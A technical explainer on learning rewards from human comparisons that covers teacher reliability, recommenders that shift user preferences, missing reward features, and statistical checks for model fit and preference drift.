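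The naive baseline is a true explore-then-commit method. For the first 50, 100 or 200 steps, it randomly alternates between pulling arms and asking for comparisons. It then estimates the rewards from one preselected teacher's answers, along with what each arm produces, and pulls the arm it estimates to be best in every remaining step. The printed algorithm sends each question to a random teacher and uses only the preselected teacher's answers, but the description of the experiments says it asks only that teacher. Two other baselines act at random throughout and never learn.

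In the first test, a system recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper are more relevant. The professors' reliabilities are 0, 0.01 and 50. In 20 versions of this task, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, ATS earned the most reward. It found the best conference about as often as the baselines that explored for 100 or 200 steps.

This is weak evidence against committing, because the baseline relied on the professor with a reliability of 0.01. In the paper's main example, where relevance ranges from 1 to 8, this professor would choose the most relevant kind of paper over the least relevant only 52% of the time, so it is surprising that the baseline found the best conference at all. When ATS couldn't choose the professor, it usually failed to find the best conference, even though it never committed. Much of ATS's advantage therefore seems to come from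 choosing whom to ask.

The measure of success also favours short exploration, because it gives later rewards less weight. Freedman and colleagues report a discount factor of 0.99 for related experiments, which puts 87% of the total weight on the first 200 steps.

The most reliable teacher isn't always the most useful, because near-certain answers reveal little about the size of the gap between two options. Answers from a teacher with a reliability of 50 would look the same whether the gap was 1 or 3. Telling those two gaps apart would take about 16 answers from a teacher with a reliability of 1, and about 40,000 from one with a reliability of 0.01. The most informative teacher for estimating the size of a gap chooses the better option about 92% of the time.

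The second test simulates a vaccine trial with two vaccines and no vaccination as the arms. The "teachers" are a symptom survey, an antigen test and a PCR test, which differ in price and accuracy. ATS found the better vaccine with few tests. The explore-then-commit baselines also found it, but spent much more on testing. A policy that chose arms at random and never tested earned slightly more than ATS, but could never identify the better vaccine. The average reward per step is 6.1 for a random arm and 7.5 for the better vaccine, so knowing which vaccine is better would earn more reward over a longer period.

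A company can detect differences in reliability by asking every rater the same question several times. If a rater picks the worse option with probability P, then the rater's reliability, β, times the reward gap between the options is log(1/P − 1). This value is 2 for a rater who picks the worse option 12% of the time and 1 for a rater who picks it 27% of the time. The reward gap is the same for both, so the first rater is twice as reliable, and the company can include this in the fit. The estimates can be rough, though. In a simulation with reliabilities of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25.

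All of this assumes that the teachers want the same thing. If 60% of people always prefer one reply and 40% always prefer the other, the pooled answers look like those of one unreliable person. Asking the same person twice reveals the difference, because each person gives the same answer both times.

### When preferences change

An answer describes what someone wanted when they gave it. In *Influencing Bandits*, Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir (2024) study a recommender whose suggestions change what people want. The recommender shows each user one of two items and records whether the user likes it.

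Their main model represents public opinion as an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for a preference for one of two items, and a randomly drawn ball determines the next user's preference. If the user likes the item shown, a ball of that item's colour is added to the urn; otherwise, a ball of the other colour is added. One response shifts opinion by 4.5 percentage points when the urn holds five balls of each colour, but by only 0.05 points when it holds 500 of each.

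The recommender's goal is for as many people as possible to prefer item 1, but how much each group likes each item is unknown. An explore-then-commit version shows items at random for m rounds, estimates the chances of a like, and then follows the policy that looks best for shifting opinion. Its random exploration therefore comes at the start, when opinion is easiest to influence.

In one of the paper's examples, the best policy eventually brings 80% of people round to item 1. Starting from an urn with five balls of each colour, the paper's formula gives these averages after 1,000 rounds, assuming that the recommender knows the best policy outside the random rounds:

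| Random rounds | Share who prefer item 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| The first 100 | 71% |
| The last 100 | 76% |

Exploring at the end would be useless in practice, but the comparison shows how much timing matters. In all of Nadkarni and colleagues' simulations, Thompson sampling did far better than explore-then-commit, even when they tried every value of m and kept the best result.

This recommender is designed to change people's preferences, and its feedback is likes and dislikes. A learner meant to serve people may change their preferences unintentionally, through the same questions and choices it uses to measure them. If customers get used to the chosen reply, their later answers will seem to confirm the choice, even if they would have been happier with another reply from the start.

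A company can check whether customers' preferences have changed by repeating old questions. If a reply won 60% of 400 comparisons in January and wins 50% of 400 in June, the drop is 2.9 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Comparing new customers with existing ones helps show whether the replies caused the change. If only existing customers' answers have changed, the likely cause is that they got used to the replies. The company should then give more weight to answers from people who haven't yet seen its chosen reply, and keep a small group of customers who still receive a mixture of replies.

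### When the reward lacks a feature

Suppose customers value each day sooner at 1.5, each extra paragraph at 1 and each point of friendliness at 2, but the learner has no feature for friendliness. In all the drafts it shows to staff, every extra paragraph comes with half a point of friendliness. The learner therefore estimates that a paragraph is worth 2 rather than 1.

The estimate predicts a gain of 0.5 from a style that is one day slower and one paragraph longer but no friendlier, while customers actually lose 0.5. More queries about the same drafts would only make the wrong estimate more precise. An optimal design wouldn't help either, because the information matrix V has no direction for friendliness. This differs from partial identifiability, where the true reward is at least among the candidates.

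One test is to have people compare two replies with identical features, shown in random order. The model must predict a 50% win rate. If one reply wins 40 out of 50 comparisons, that is more than four standard errors from 50%, so something outside the feature list matters to people. The company should ask them what made the difference, add a feature for it, and collect comparisons in which that feature varies independently of the others.

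Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, deal with a related problem, in which a feature is on the list but people have taught it poorly. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping it away from a laptop and pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot starts with a diagnosis of which features the demonstrations taught well, which they taught poorly and which are irrelevant, and then does two things:

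- It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, treats the weights of the poorly taught ones as unknown, and pulls the irrelevant weights towards zero. Choosing queries by information gain then leads it to ask mostly about the poorly taught features.
- It tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to concentrate on those. It assumes that their answers depend only on these features, so two trajectories that match on them would teach it nothing.

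In simulations with a robot arm, changing the starting beliefs raised the reward after five queries by an average of 13%, and by as much as 30.8%, compared with standard active learning. In a study with 12 people, the new starting beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis in this study. In practice, a feature missing from the original list can't appear in the diagnosis, so the method can't discover it.

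The explanations can also become harmful. When only one feature was poorly taught, performance in the simulations rose and then fell, because the answers didn't show how to weigh that feature against the others. Some participants had the same concern and wanted to balance all the features themselves. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instructions as the robot learns, but haven't tested this.

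### Checking the reward before and after committing

The first check is to hold back some answers when fitting the reward and see whether it predicts them. In the cup example, suppose the robot's owners hold back 100 queries for each pair of policies. These are the results to expect if people judge decisions and the learner assumes partial return:

| First trajectory | Second trajectory | Queries | Predicted wins for the first | Actual wins for the first |
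|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Stack arrives safely | 75 | 28 | 55 |
| One at a time | Stack falls | 25 | 14 | 18 |
| One at a time | Wait | 100 | 63 | 88 |
| Stack arrives safely | Wait | 75 | 56 | 55 |
| Stack falls | Wait | 25 | 14 | 18 |

The model's predicted number of wins in the first row is off by 27, more than six standard errors, even though it predicts the winner in 199 of the 300 queries (66%), which may look acceptable for noisy answers. Its average loss over all the queries is 0.64, compared with 0.51 for the regret model with the true rewards and 0.69 for a coin toss. The owners should therefore check each kind of comparison separately and try more than one model of how people answer.

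To find out how accurate a model could be, they can ask the same people the same 300 questions again some days later. If people choose the more popular answer with probability p, their two answers agree with probability a = p² + (1 − p)². The best possible accuracy is therefore about

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

In this example, the answers would agree about 67% of the time, which limits the model's accuracy to 79%, or between 74% and 83% allowing for chance. The model's 66% is well below that, so inconsistent answers can't explain all of its errors. If the answers had agreed only 56% of the time, the limit would have been 67%, and the model would have been about as accurate as possible. The limit will be too high if people remember their first answers.

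The owners should next check how well the queries cover the chosen policy. For each strong rival, they should use √(zᵀV⁻¹z) to find the margin of error for the estimated lead. If the margin is larger than the lead and a mistake would be serious, they should ask more questions about that pair. To guard against over-optimisation, they should also have people judge some of the chosen policy's own trajectories. The cup example would pass this check because every pair has had plenty of queries, but good coverage can't correct a wrong model of how people answer.

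After committing, the company needs a rule for when to start exploring again, and should set it before seeing any new answers. Suppose its chosen reply beats the closest rival 60% of the time. It can continue to show both replies to one customer in 100 and keep a score, starting at 0. It adds 1 when the chosen reply loses and subtracts 1 when it wins, but never lets the score fall below 0. If the score reaches 12, the company starts exploring again.

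This is a version of the cumulative sum test that factories use to detect when a machine has drifted. If nothing changes, a false alarm occurs about once in 1,900 queries. If the chosen reply's win rate falls to 40%, the alarm comes after about 50 queries. With 10,000 customers a month, false alarms occur roughly every 19 months, and a drop that large takes about two weeks to detect. The company should change the rival replies from time to time, because the test can't detect growing demand for a reply that customers are never shown.

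When exploration reopens, the company should first repeat some of the old questions. If the answers have changed, it should collect new ones and give the old ones less weight. If the answers are the same but the reward still predicts them badly, the old answers remain useful. In that case, the company should look for a missing feature or try another model of how people answer before buying more labels.
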